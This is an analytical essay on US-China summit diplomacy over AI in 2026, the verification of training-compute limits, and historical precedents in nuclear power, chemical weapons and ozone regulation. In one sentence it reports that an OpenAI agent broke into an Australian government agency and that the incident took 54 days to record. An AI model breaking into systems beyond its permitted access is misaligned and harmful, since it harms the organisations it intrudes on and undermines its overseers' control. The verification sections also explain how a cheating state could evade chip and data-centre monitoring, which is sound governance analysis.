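How much insurance a country needs depends on what it would lose. The Australian government has told its agencies that they "do not need access to the most advanced frontier AI models to stay protected" and should first fix long-neglected security basics, according to iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*. This advice is sensible and inexpensive for the next year or so, but it will be harder to follow if attackers' models keep improving at the rate the British institute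 measured. In October, researchers used AI to find critical flaws in a common programming language, and several Australian government websites had to go offline while staff patched them.

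## A possible agreement between the United States and China

President Trump and President Xi Jinping of China met three times in 2026, in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen, and their governments discussed AI around each meeting. By early December they had agreed to keep talking, to warn each other about serious AI incidents and to keep humans involved in major military decisions. They had not agreed to limit what American or Chinese developers may build.

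Either leader would find it very hard to make such a limit believable. Neither can give orders to the other's companies, and no court could force either government to keep its word.

### What the two governments have said

Trump's visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May led to an agreement to open talks on AI safety. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reported that the delegations also planned a protocol of best practices to stop non-state groups from exploiting the strongest models. This was an easy subject to start with, since neither government wants criminals to have a cyber weapon.

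After Xi visited Washington in September, each government published its own account of what they had agreed. Both announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that, according to the White House, both sides had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". But the Chinese State Council's version, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026), calls it "AI" throughout. The difference is harmless, but it suggests that the two governments could have trouble with harder terms that they would have to define in the same way.

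After the Shenzhen meeting in November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announced an understanding about military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes two versions from the same interview: that humans should "always be involved" in any military decision that AI makes, and that no "major military operation" should begin without a human, which would not cover smaller operations. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the understanding will work. In November 2024, Xi and President Biden had made a narrower statement that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

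A president can order generals to keep a human in charge without any developer's agreement, but outsiders can't see whether the generals obey. An officer who approves a hundred targets an hour on a computer's advice is technically involved in the decision, and a foreign government could hardly tell that officer from one who studies each target.

The incident channel depends much more on companies. Berkowitz points out that nobody has said which incidents would justify using it. A government also can't pass on a warning it hasn't received, and OpenAI took 54 days to record its own agent's break-in at an Australian agency. Since November 2025, Chinese rules have required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents to officials within hours. Congress has passed no similar requirement for frontier developers, and the bill that would have created one failed in September. For the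 channel to be useful, Trump needs either companies that report incidents voluntarily or a law that requires them to.

Bessent also expected the two countries to share ways of testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Developers have most of that knowledge, so this plan needs their information too. Trump and Xi were next due to meet in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

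### Which executives were in the room

American executives were much more visible at these meetings than Chinese ones. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, attended the summits in May and September. The guest list for the White House dinner on 24 September had 134 names, 19 of them from the Chinese delegation, according to Gulf Times' *China leaves business leaders at home for Washington summit* (2026). The American guests included Sam Altman, Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk. Musk, Huang and Lisa Su, who runs the chip company AMD, sat at Trump's table, according to The News International's *Inside Trump's Xi dinner* (2026).

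Xi brought no business leaders, although 15 had travelled with him in 2015. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group told AFP, in a report carried by Gulf Times, that private companies in China have little leverage over the government, unlike Musk or Tim Cook with Trump. That may be right, but the executives' absence is weak evidence for it, because Chen also understood that Beijing had wanted to bring some and that bureaucracy and visa problems stopped the plan.

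Executives also gained little from attending the dinner. Nvidia had long lobbied to sell more chips to China, and in December 2025 Trump allowed it to sell the H200, a powerful chip but not its best. In November 2026 the H200 was still the most advanced chip that China could buy under licence, and the Commerce Department had just tightened the rules on Chinese companies renting chips abroad. Before the Shenzhen meeting, a US official said, "We do not negotiate American export controls" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *China's tech bosses and Musk head to Shenzhen for APEC CEO summit*).

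### The dispute over training on American models' answers

While the leaders were meeting, their governments were arguing about whether Chinese companies had copied American models by training their own models on the American models' answers, a practice called distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

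The US government took up the complaint. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) describes a memo in which Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, alleged that Chinese groups were stealing American companies' best models on an "industrial" scale. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that three US security agencies named six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, on 8 September, two weeks before Xi's visit.

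China had already rejected the charge. In July its Commerce Ministry said that threatening the companies with sanctions had no factual or legal basis and amounted to "AI hegemony", according to Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to stop threatening sanctions against Chinese AI firms* (2026). In talks with U.S. officials that month, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique, Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. They had a point, since developers everywhere use distillation and it is not illegal in itself. But OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models, and creating thousands of fake accounts to get around that ban is harder to defend.

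Beijing defended its companies without accepting responsibility for them. International law generally allows this. Under the UN International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, a state is responsible for a private company's conduct if it directs or controls that conduct, or later adopts it as its own. Saying that a company did nothing wrong does not clearly meet either condition.

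An AI agreement would therefore need to state explicitly that each government is responsible for its developers. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 has a similar clause, which makes states responsible for what their companies do in space and requires them to authorise and continually supervise it. The United States licenses private rocket launches for this reason. It would have to accept a similar duty over OpenAI and Anthropic, but Trump has so far ruled out mandatory licensing of models.

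Much of the evidence about distillation is in American developers' records, so Washington needs their information to make its case. China can't easily check those records, and American officials can't simply ask the Chinese companies. *Chinese tech firms' 'snub' to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution* (Razdan, 2026) reports that the firms refused to meet a visiting American delegation in July.

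### How China controls its developers

The US government showed in June that it could take a model offline in an evening, but unlike China, it has no permanent system for approving models. Under Chinese rules that took effect in August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and register before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. The company applies through the local branch of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. By the end of 2024 the regulator had registered 302 services.

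Under a technical standard from February 2024, the company must prepare at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 percent of the model's sampled answers must be acceptable. The company must also prepare at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95 percent of them. The tests mainly cover forbidden speech, such as calls to overthrow the socialist system, so a model could pass easily and still be very good at breaking into computers. The rules also exempt models that a company does not offer to the public, but an agreement about dangerous research would have to cover those models.

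The Communist Party has quieter ways of influencing companies. Its constitution calls for a party branch in any organisation with at least three party members. In 2021 a state-backed fund bought 1 percent of a Beijing subsidiary of ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, which gave it the right to appoint a director. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support the state's intelligence work.

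The Chinese government's actions against technology companies in 2020 and 2021 show how severely it will treat them. In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, criticised financial regulators in a speech. Less than two weeks later, regulators halted the share offering of Ant Group, a payments company he controlled, two days before trading was to begin. The offering would have been the largest in history up to then. Regulators fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion) in April 2021. That July they ordered app stores to remove the ride-hailing company Didi, days after it had listed in New York against officials' wishes, and banned for-profit tutoring of children in school subjects.

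No American president has treated a technology company as harshly as China treated Jack Ma's. Anthropic sued the Pentagon and won part of its case, whereas Ma largely disappeared from public life.

### The limits of that control

Officials still need companies to tell them which rules are workable. A draft of the 2023 rules would have made developers guarantee that their training data were true and accurate, which is impossible for a model trained on billions of web pages. After companies and legal scholars objected, the regulator asked only for "effective measures" to improve the data and added the exemption for research. Chinese developers apparently had as much success in changing that draft as American developers had with California's, though they had to be more deferential.

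Beijing's severity also drove investors away, led technology companies to cut jobs and slowed growth. By 2023 officials were promising to support private business, and in February 2025 Xi invited Ma and other executives to a meeting and encouraged them to "show their talents". Beijing would find it harder to lead the world in AI if it frightened its best engineers too often.

Chinese cities compete to attract AI companies with subsidies and cheap computing, and MIT Technology Review's *China built hundreds of AI data centers to catch the AI boom* (2025) found that many of the resulting sites stood idle. If Beijing agreed to limit data centres, a mayor who had borrowed heavily to build one would have a good reason not to report it.

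No one can control model weights once they have been openly released. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot have published models that anyone can download. Beijing could forbid future releases, but it can't recall the copies already on computers in Brazil or Texas. Washington has the same problem with the models Meta and OpenAI have published.

These limits could make an agreement more fragile. If an American developer broke the rules, Beijing might believe that Trump hadn't known. If a Chinese developer broke them, many people in Washington would assume that Xi had approved it, because they see Chinese companies as arms of the state. Putnam's distinction between leaders who won't keep a promise and leaders who can't would be especially hard to apply.

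### Why command does not create trust

A government that can order its developers to obey a treaty can also order them to break it in secret. It can forbid employees to speak, and it controls the courts and newspapers that might expose the violation. England's kings before 1688 had the same problem when they borrowed money, because lenders had little means of making a king keep his promise to repay.

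The best precedent is the September 2015 agreement between Xi and President Obama that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the theft of trade secrets over the internet to help its companies. The security firm FireEye found in 2016 that break-ins by groups based in China had fallen sharply, although the fall had begun in 2014, before the agreement. By 2018 American officials were accusing China of violating it. The agreement contained no means of verification, so both governments had to rely on spies and security companies to detect violations, and an accused government could deny the charge.

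Some political scientists think authoritarian leaders can make more credible commitments than this suggests. Weeks (2008) argued in *Autocratic Audience Costs* that many of them fear punishment by powerful colleagues, much as democratic leaders fear voters. Weiss (2013), in *Authoritarian Signaling, Mass Audiences, and Nationalist Protest in China*, found that Beijing can show resolve by allowing nationalist protests that would be risky to suppress later. But both mechanisms work best for promises to stand firm, and Chinese nationalists are unlikely to protest if their government secretly trains a larger AI model than it promised.

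American promises have a different weakness. A treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate, and a president can usually abandon an agreement made without the Senate as easily as a predecessor made it. Trump's government imposed and lifted its controls on Anthropic within 18 days. Chinese negotiators would be foolish to count on American policy staying the same for ten years.

More cooperative executives would not be enough to make an agreement between the United States and China credible. Even a sincere promise from DeepSeek would not reassure the US government, because the Chinese government could overrule the company. An agreement would have to work even if a government and its developers colluded to deceive the other side.

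### Counting the chips

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) looks for checks that would hold up against a determined effort to cheat, and finds several that could work after further research. Most begin with chips, because training a frontier model takes an enormous number of them and few companies can make them.

Suppose the United States and China agree that neither will let anyone train a model using more than 10²⁷ calculations without telling the other. Inspectors would first need to know how many advanced chips each country has. Nvidia knows how many it has sold, and the Taiwanese company TSMC, which makes them, knows how many it has produced. The US government can order Nvidia to disclose its records. But China also has its own chips, which Huawei designs and the Chinese manufacturer SMIC produces, and only the Chinese government can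 order those companies to disclose theirs. Inspectors could check SMIC's figures against the number of silicon wafers and memory chips it uses.

This step requires information from the chipmakers but nothing from the frontier developers. Its main weakness is smuggling. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) estimates that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000.

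A chip's response time can also help to show where it is. A server in a known place sends the chip a coded message and measures how long the reply takes. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes four milliseconds or less, the chip must be within about 600 kilometres of the server. A cheat can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away but can't make it seem closer. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built optional software of this kind. Chipmakers have to install the feature, and buyers have to trust it. In July 2025, Chinese regulators had summoned Nvidia over claims that its H20 chips could track their owners or be shut down remotely, which Nvidia denied.

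### Finding the data centre

The size of a training run determines how many chips it needs:

chips = total calculations ÷ (calculations per second per chip × share of capacity used × seconds)

Suppose a developer wants to finish a run of 10²⁷ calculations in 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, using chips that can each do 10¹⁵ calculations a second. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume the developer gets 40 percent of their capacity. The run then needs 10²⁷ ÷ (10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million), or about 320,000 chips. If each uses 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and networking, the site draws about 450 megawatts, roughly as much as 375,000 American homes.

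A data centre of this size is hard to hide because it needs a large substation or its own power plant and has to get rid of all its heat. Satellites can photograph the buildings and cooling equipment, and the research group Epoch AI already uses commercial satellite images and public permits to estimate the power of large data centres. A government with spy satellites can do better, and it needs no company's help to find a site this large.

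The middle smuggling estimate of 140,000 chips in one year is nearly half of what the run in this example requires, so even an honest count of legal sales could miss a large part of a secret project. But running the smuggled chips in one place would take about 200 megawatts, and satellites might find the building even though the chips did not appear in sales records.

The photographs can't show what the chips are doing. The same 450 megawatts could train a forbidden model, answer questions from millions of customers or forecast the weather. A developer could also spread one training run over several sites, as Google did with its first Gemini Ultra model, and ten sites of 45 megawatts would attract much less attention than one of 450.

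### Inspecting the site and checking its work

At this point inspectors have to go inside, which requires the host government's permission and the help of whoever runs the building, often a cloud company such as Amazon or Microsoft that rents chips to developers. Inspectors could check serial numbers against the chipmakers' lists, read the electricity meters and look at how cables connect the machines. Training on many thousands of chips usually requires heavy, regular traffic between them, while a model answering customers can run on small groups of chips with little traffic between groups. The developer renting the chips doesn't have to consent, since its own government can order the cloud company to let the inspectors in.

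Finding out what the chips computed is much harder. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a method that resembles a financial audit. The developer keeps a record of its training run, including the data, the code and copies of the weights saved at regular intervals. The inspector chooses some intervals at random, repeats the calculations and checks that they produce the recorded weights.

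The inspector doesn't need to repeat the whole run to detect falsification. Suppose the record has 10,000 intervals and the developer has falsified 100 of them. If the inspector repeats 300 intervals at random, or 3 percent of the run, the chance of including at least one false interval is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 percent.

Even a perfect record of one run doesn't show whether the developer left out another. Inspectors also have to account for how every chip was used at all times, so they still need the chip count and the electricity readings. This step depends on developers more than any other step does, since only they can supply the records and explain them. Their governments can order them to do so, but an unwilling engineer could make the records very tedious to follow.

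*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) recommends using several verification methods at once and describes six largely independent layers. One uses security features inside the chips, two use monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, for example through programmes that protect whistleblowers. If each layer had only a 30 percent chance of exposing a violation, and each failed independently, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.7⁶, or 88 percent. A trick that defeated all three technical layers would reduce that chance to 66 percent.

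The layers that rely on people would probably work better in the United States. Employees of OpenAI and Anthropic have repeatedly taken their concerns to journalists, while a Chinese engineer who did so could face prison. American negotiators might fairly object that violations by their own side would be exposed sooner. An agreement could offer whistleblowers and their families a home abroad, though the Chinese government would be unlikely to welcome that.

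### Protecting secrets

Both countries would worry that inspectors were spies. The records that prove a training run was legal also contain the methods that make a developer's models better than its competitors', and anyone who stole a copy of the weights would have the entire model. Coe and Vaynman (2020) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this problem has prevented many agreements. Inspections that reveal enough to catch cheating can also reveal enough to help an enemy, and for some weapons this is unavoidable.

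Software might allow a better compromise than missiles do, because a computer can check a secret without showing it to a person. The two countries could build a small data centre together, with each side inspecting the equipment. The developer's records would go in, the machines would repeat the chosen calculations, and only a "match" or "no match" would come out. (Inspectors of the chemical industry have long had to check factories without carrying off their recipes.)

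That requires engineering from chipmakers and security specialists in both countries, and each side would have to be confident that the other had not hidden anything in the hardware. Chinese officials who suspect that ordinary Nvidia chips are used to spy on them will not readily accept a monitoring chip from the same company. Separate devices may be easier to trust than features built into a chip, because both sides can take the devices apart. Baker and colleagues warn that many of these tools do not yet exist or have not faced serious attempts to defeat them, so Trump and Xi could not have signed a well-verified limit in Miami even if they had wanted to.

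### How the evidence could shrink

The example of 320,000 chips assumes that a developer violating the agreement would take 90 days. A developer willing to take 360 days would need only a quarter as many.

Better training methods reduce the evidence further. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with an uncertainty range of 5 to 14 months. At the eight-month rate, a developer two years from now could match a model trained today with 10²⁷ calculations by using an eighth as many.

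| What the developer does | Chips | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Trains with 10²⁷ calculations in 90 days | 320,000 | 450 MW |
| Takes 360 days | 80,000 | 112 MW |
| Waits two years for better methods, then takes 90 days | 40,000 | 56 MW |
| Waits two years, then takes 360 days | 10,000 | 14 MW |
| Runs one copy of a stolen or published model | 8 | 0.01 MW |

A 14-megawatt data centre is ordinary, and satellite images would not distinguish it from hundreds of others. Better chips would further reduce the power needed. So a fixed limit of 10²⁷ might be easy to verify at first but allow much more dangerous models a few years later.

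The last row poses the biggest problem for an agreement about training. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about one terabyte at one byte each, so a thief could carry it on a pocket drive. A single server with eight H200 chips has enough memory to run it. Inspectors could account for every training run in China and still miss a copied American model. Distillation causes a similar problem because it lets the copying company skip some of the expensive work that the limit was supposed to make visible. An unnamed American official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason Chinese models had caught up as far as they had, though people familiar with the Chinese developers considered it one of several reasons.

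Keeping model weights secure depends heavily on developers, and of the pledges they made to the White House, outsiders could verify those on weight security the least. A president who promised China that a dangerous model would be kept secure would need Anthropic or OpenAI to have the skill to secure it, and the threat of a fine can't substitute for that skill.

Negotiators could respond by setting the limit much lower. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) proposes banning training runs above 10²⁴ calculations, a thousandth of the amount in the example, and monitoring any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s. Such a limit would leave far less room for cheating, but it would also bring universities and ordinary companies under inspection and stop the leading developers from training new frontier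 models. Neither Trump nor Xi has shown any sign of wanting such broad restrictions.

Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into more efficient training, since better methods would eventually make even a low limit ineffective. This restriction would be the hardest to verify because a researcher can test an idea on a few chips and explain it to a colleague in conversation. Each government would have to rely largely on whistleblowers, intelligence and the other side's willingness to police its own scientists.

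## Nuclear energy, chemical weapons and ozone: three earlier cases

Long before AI, leaders made promises about dangerous technologies that companies built or ran. The chemical company DuPont was involved in three of the best-known cases. It built and ran reactors that made plutonium for American bombs, and one of its executives signed a letter urging the Senate to ratify the Chemical Weapons Convention. It was also the world's largest producer of the chemicals that were damaging the ozone layer.

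### Who owned the plutonium

In the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, the U.S. Congress made a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, the owner of all fissionable material in the country. This meant plutonium, enriched uranium and anything else that could release large amounts of energy through a chain reaction. Existing owners lost their title but were entitled to fair compensation. The Commission also owned every plant that could make such material, except research facilities too small to produce enough for a bomb within a reasonable time. Companies needed a licence to sell mined uranium ore, unless the quantity was trivial.

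The Commission could still hire companies to run its plants. These contractors had to send it reports, accept frequent inspections, follow its safety and security rules, and get its permission before subcontracting any work. At least once a year, the president decided how much material the plants should make, and could therefore order less plutonium even if the contractors objected.

The government owned the plants but did not have people who could run them. DuPont had built the Hanford reactors during the war for a fee of one dollar. It wanted to leave afterwards, so the government had to find a replacement, General Electric. In 1950 President Truman asked DuPont to build new reactors at Savannah River in South Carolina, and it agreed. The government also had to make such work attractive. The *Legislative History of Government Contractor Indemnification Under the Price-Anderson Act* (2021)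 explains that the law still requires the Energy Department to cover its contractors' liability to the public for a nuclear accident.

Ownership also made it easier to keep promises to other countries. In 1963 President Kennedy agreed with Britain and the Soviet Union to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. He needed no company's permission, because the government owned the weapons and the test sites. According to Krepon, Smithson and Parachini (1997), in *The Battle to Obtain U.S. Ratification of the Chemical Weapons Convention*, the Senate approved the treaty within seven weeks, after Kennedy accepted four "safeguards" to win over doubtful senators. One was to keep the weapons laboratories modern and well staffed. The University of California ran two of them, so the government still relied on a contractor's scientists for expertise.

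### What private nuclear power cost the government

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* allowed companies to own and run reactors under licence, although the government kept ownership of the fuel for another ten years. Companies were slow to do so, and EBSCO's *Price-Anderson Act Limits Nuclear Liability* notes that the high cost of insurance was holding back private investment. Insurers would cover only about $60 million per reactor, while a government study in March 1957 estimated that the worst accident could cause $7 billion in property damage. General Electric and Westinghouse, which made reactors, told Congress they would not go ahead without protection.

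Congress gave the nuclear industry what it wanted in the Price-Anderson Act, which became law on 2 September 1957. The act limited the industry's liability for an accident to $560 million, of which the government would pay $500 million. If the worst accident had happened, people who lost property would have recovered at most eight cents for every dollar of damage.

This is the best historical support for the strong claim that leaders need executives' consent, because the companies could lawfully refuse to build reactors and the government changed the law to persuade them. But Congress had already turned down the option of public construction. In 1956 Senator Albert Gore Sr. and Representative Chet Holifield proposed that the Atomic Energy Commission build power reactors itself, and their bill passed the Senate but failed in the House. Britain opened a publicly owned nuclear power station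 the same year. Congress needed the companies' consent because it had decided that private companies should build the reactors.

The concession was also hard to withdraw. Congress had limited the Act to ten years, expecting the industry to accept the risk once it had more experience. According to a critical history in the Multinational Monitor (1986), Congress extended it in 1966 and 1975, and industry representatives testified that nuclear power was not viable without it. Officials agreed, and a memo in the White House's *Enrolled Bill H.R. 15323* (1974) described the threat of enormous claims as "a major, if not fatal, obstacle". In 2024 Congress extended the Act to the end of 2065, 108 years after it was passed.

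The public has at least received better terms over time. The owner of a reactor must now carry $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, all owners of covered reactors must contribute up to $165.9 million per reactor, bringing the total available to about $16.3 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). This gives each owner a strong reason to care how safely the others run their reactors.

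### Why chemical companies accepted inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in January 1993, bans the development, production, possession and use of chemical weapons. Compliance is difficult to verify because ordinary factories can make such weapons. The Office of Technology Assessment's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993) gives the example of thiodiglycol, a solvent in ballpoint pen ink that a chemist can turn into mustard agent in one step. The United States alone had about 20,000 chemical plants, and satellite images could not show which of them were making weapons.

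American chemical companies helped persuade the Senate not to ratify the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which banned poison gas in war. But the public outcry over napalm and the herbicide Agent Orange during the Vietnam War convinced many of them that military work was bad for their image. Their main trade body, the Chemical Manufacturers Association (CMA), began supporting a worldwide ban in 1978. The Office of Technology Assessment explains that the CMA's members no longer made chemical weapons, so a ban would cost them no sales. They also preferred helping to write the rules to having rules imposed on them, and they knew that opposing a ban would look terrible.

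The CMA helped the government test inspection procedures. In February 1989 Akzo volunteered its plant in West Virginia for a three-day mock inspection, which government officials carried out under an agreement with the CMA. Lewis (1989) reports in *Procedures Tested for a Chemical Arms Ban* that the Soviet Union, Brazil, Hungary and others had recently held their own mock inspections, so negotiators did not depend on American companies alone for this experience.

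In 1991 the CMA and its foreign counterparts asked negotiators for broader inspections than the US government proved willing to accept. They proposed random checks on any plant capable of making chemical weapons, including the many plants in developing countries that handled none of the listed chemicals. This would have spread the burden among more companies and made it riskier to cheat in an ordinary factory. The US government liked the idea at first but later helped to narrow it because inspectors might have gained access to sensitive military sites.

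### Keeping the recipes secret

The companies worried most that foreign inspectors would steal their trade secrets. To test this risk, the government held a trial inspection at a Monsanto plant in Luling, Louisiana, and asked a Monsanto engineer who did not know the plant to act as a spy. The engineer learned enough from the equipment and the plant's records to save a competitor significant time and money. This was probably close to a worst case, because the engineer spent two and a half days doing nothing else and had less supervision than the other inspectors.

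The Chemical Weapons Convention protects trade secrets by limiting inspectors to what they need to know. An inspector checking that a plant isn't making sarin doesn't need to know the temperature at which it makes weedkiller. The company can cover sensitive equipment and plan a route that avoids unrelated work. It can also ask inspectors to analyse samples on site and to test only for chemicals listed in the convention. Most commercial plants get two to five days' notice, and a routine inspection lasts one to four days. The Office of Technology Assessment thought a determined competitor would usually find it easier to bribe an employee than to plant a spy among the inspectors.

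Negotiators could probably have written a verifiable treaty without the CMA by hiring chemical engineers and learning from other countries' trials. This would have taken longer, and they might have demanded records that no plant kept or failed to protect important records.

Once the rules existed, the U.S. government didn't need companies' consent to apply them. The Department of Commerce's *Chemical Weapons Convention regulations* are based on a 1998 law that lets the government require companies to report their chemicals and admit inspectors. If a company refuses an inspection, officials can ask a judge for a warrant.

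### The ratification vote in 1997

Presidents Reagan and Bush had shaped the convention, but President Clinton had to get it through a Senate that Republicans had controlled since 1995. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997) records a hearing on 15 April, two weeks before the treaty was due to take effect with or without the United States. Frederick Webber, the CMA's president, brought a letter of support signed by leaders of Dow, Monsanto, DuPont and many other companies. He told senators that only about 200 American sites would face both reporting duties and inspections, and that most of them belonged to CMA members.

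The CMA's members had a commercial reason to support ratification, because the treaty restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries that stay out, and Webber's industry exported more than $60 billion of chemicals a year. American negotiators had insisted on these penalties to put pressure on other countries. The Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* suggested that the industry hoped to sell more dangerous chemicals to countries like Iran. Webber called such charges shameful and pointed to the industry's long support for American export controls.

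Jesse Helms, the Republican who chaired the committee, had a fairer complaint. He said the CMA spoke for only 191 companies, while the treaty would affect at least 3,000 and perhaps 8,000. Large companies could afford lawyers to handle the paperwork, and the paperwork might even protect them from smaller competitors. Joe Biden, then the committee's senior Democrat, replied that the great majority of affected companies would only have to fill in a short form. One businessman who testified against the treaty, a pipe manufacturer, turned out not to be subject to inspection.

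The Senate approved the treaty on 24 April by 74 votes to 26. The treaty needed a two-thirds majority, so it would have failed if eight of its supporters had voted no. The CMA could quite plausibly have changed that many votes by opposing it, so Clinton probably did need the industry's support, or at least its silence.

Still, the industry's support was not enough by itself. In August 1996, the industry was already lobbying for ratification, but some Republican staff refused even to meet its representatives, and the White House withdrew the treaty the next month. Krepon and colleagues conclude that the treaty would probably have failed without the Republican majority leader, Trent Lott, who obtained 28 conditions from Clinton. One condition bars samples from leaving the United States for analysis. The treaty already protected company secrets, and Clinton's staff had offered this concession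 before Republican staff insisted on it. Other countries could copy the condition to make inspections less effective.

Congress then took another year and a half to pass the law that made companies comply. Inspectors did not visit American industrial sites until May 2000, according to the Defense Threat Reduction Agency. For three years the United States failed to keep part of its promise, even though the largest companies were ready to help.

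### DuPont changes sides on ozone

Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, aerosol sprays and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs released chlorine high in the atmosphere, where it destroyed the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet light. DuPont had more than half of American CFC production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. According to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997), DuPont promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat, while asking officials to wait two or three years for better evidence.

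DuPont could not stop the first restrictions. Consumers began to avoid aerosols that contained CFCs, and in March 1978 three federal agencies banned the chemicals as propellants. But European governments rejected the American approach, and European companies kept selling CFCs for sprays. The ban led American producers to lose an estimated 20 percent of the world market. The US government could therefore restrict CFCs at home without DuPont's consent, but it could not protect the ozone layer unless other governments also acted.

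In the early 1980s new reports lowered the estimates of ozone loss, and the Reagan administration showed little interest in further rules. DuPont then stopped funding its research into substitutes. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. In 1986 DuPont's own scientists calculated that growing CFC production would cause serious damage, and one of its managers became convinced that strict American regulation was coming unless the industry acted first. That September, DuPont announced that it supported an international limit on CFCs.

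DuPont also had a commercial reason. The two main CFCs brought in little profit, while DuPont expected their substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much. If a substitute sold for seven times the price and customers bought only a quarter as much of it, revenue would still rise by 75 percent. Customers would hardly notice the higher price, since a $600 refrigerator that contained $1 of CFCs would cost only $6 more to make with the substitute. In the formula used earlier, G, the gain from breaking the rule, had become negative for DuPont, as long as its competitors had to obey the rule too.

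The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 committed its members to halve CFC production by the end of the century. DuPont preferred this to the faster phase-out that America's Environmental Protection Agency wanted. According to Greenpeace's critical history, *Du Pont*, the company's chairman, Richard Heckert, defended its position in a letter to senators on 4 March 1988, saying the evidence did not yet call for dramatic cuts. Eleven days later an international panel reported that ozone was already declining over the northern hemisphere, and on 24 March DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

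Heckert said DuPont had acted as soon as it had hard evidence. Maxwell and Briscoe add that a DuPont vice-president had warned colleagues that a competitor might make the announcement first and get the credit. Both explanations are plausible, but DuPont would not have moved so fast for either reason if it had not already expected to make money from substitutes.

### Which came first, the substitutes or the rules?

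People sometimes say the Montreal Protocol succeeded because companies happened to have substitutes for CFCs, which made it possible for governments to agree to give them up. DuPont's scientists had identified several candidates by the late 1970s, and in 1986 the industry admitted that it could develop substitutes within about five years. When DuPont changed its position, European producers were suspicious and thought it must have made a technical breakthrough.

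The dates better support the other account, that companies developed substitutes because they expected regulation. DuPont abandoned its research when regulation looked unlikely and resumed it when regulation looked likely. In March 1988, six months after governments had signed the Protocol, company officials said that alternatives for important uses such as refrigeration were still at least five years away, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*. Heckert wrote that substitutes "could never hope to compete" because they cost more. Nobody would have bought them in large quantities while cheaper CFCs were legal.

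The first account is still partly right. Governments could demand substitutes much more easily when chemists had some idea of what the substitutes would be, and might not have agreed to halve production if nobody had known how to keep food cold without CFCs.

Other companies were also more inventive than DuPont expected. It hoped to sell a new solvent to electronics manufacturers, but they switched to water or redesigned their processes so that circuit boards needed no cleaning. Falkner (2005) argues that the 1987 agreement was only a partial solution, and that companies that used CFCs, as well as those that made them, mattered greatly in turning it into a full phase-out. A government may therefore need engineering work from an industry without needing it from the company that sells the dangerous product.

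DuPont's consent did not give it control over later policy either. In 1990 governments agreed to end CFC production by 2000, and Congress taxed the extra profits that producers would make as supplies ran short. Over DuPont's objections, Congress also limited some of the substitutes DuPont planned to sell, because they also did some damage to the ozone layer. The Protocol has stopped 99 percent of the world's production of ozone-destroying substances, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (2018).

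### How far the comparisons with AI hold

| | Nuclear energy | Chemical weapons | CFCs | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of companies | A few contractors and reactor makers at first | Thousands, with about 200 US sites facing both reports and inspections | Fewer than six major producers | A few leading developers, with others months behind |
| Visibility | Large plants and measurable material | Low, because ordinary plants can make weapons | Sales figures and measurements of the atmosphere | Large data centres are visible, but their calculations and copied models are not |
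| Substitutes | Coal, oil and gas for electricity | Other weapons for armies, and legal products for companies | Known but expensive, and years from the market | Weaker models for many tasks, but not for the hardest |
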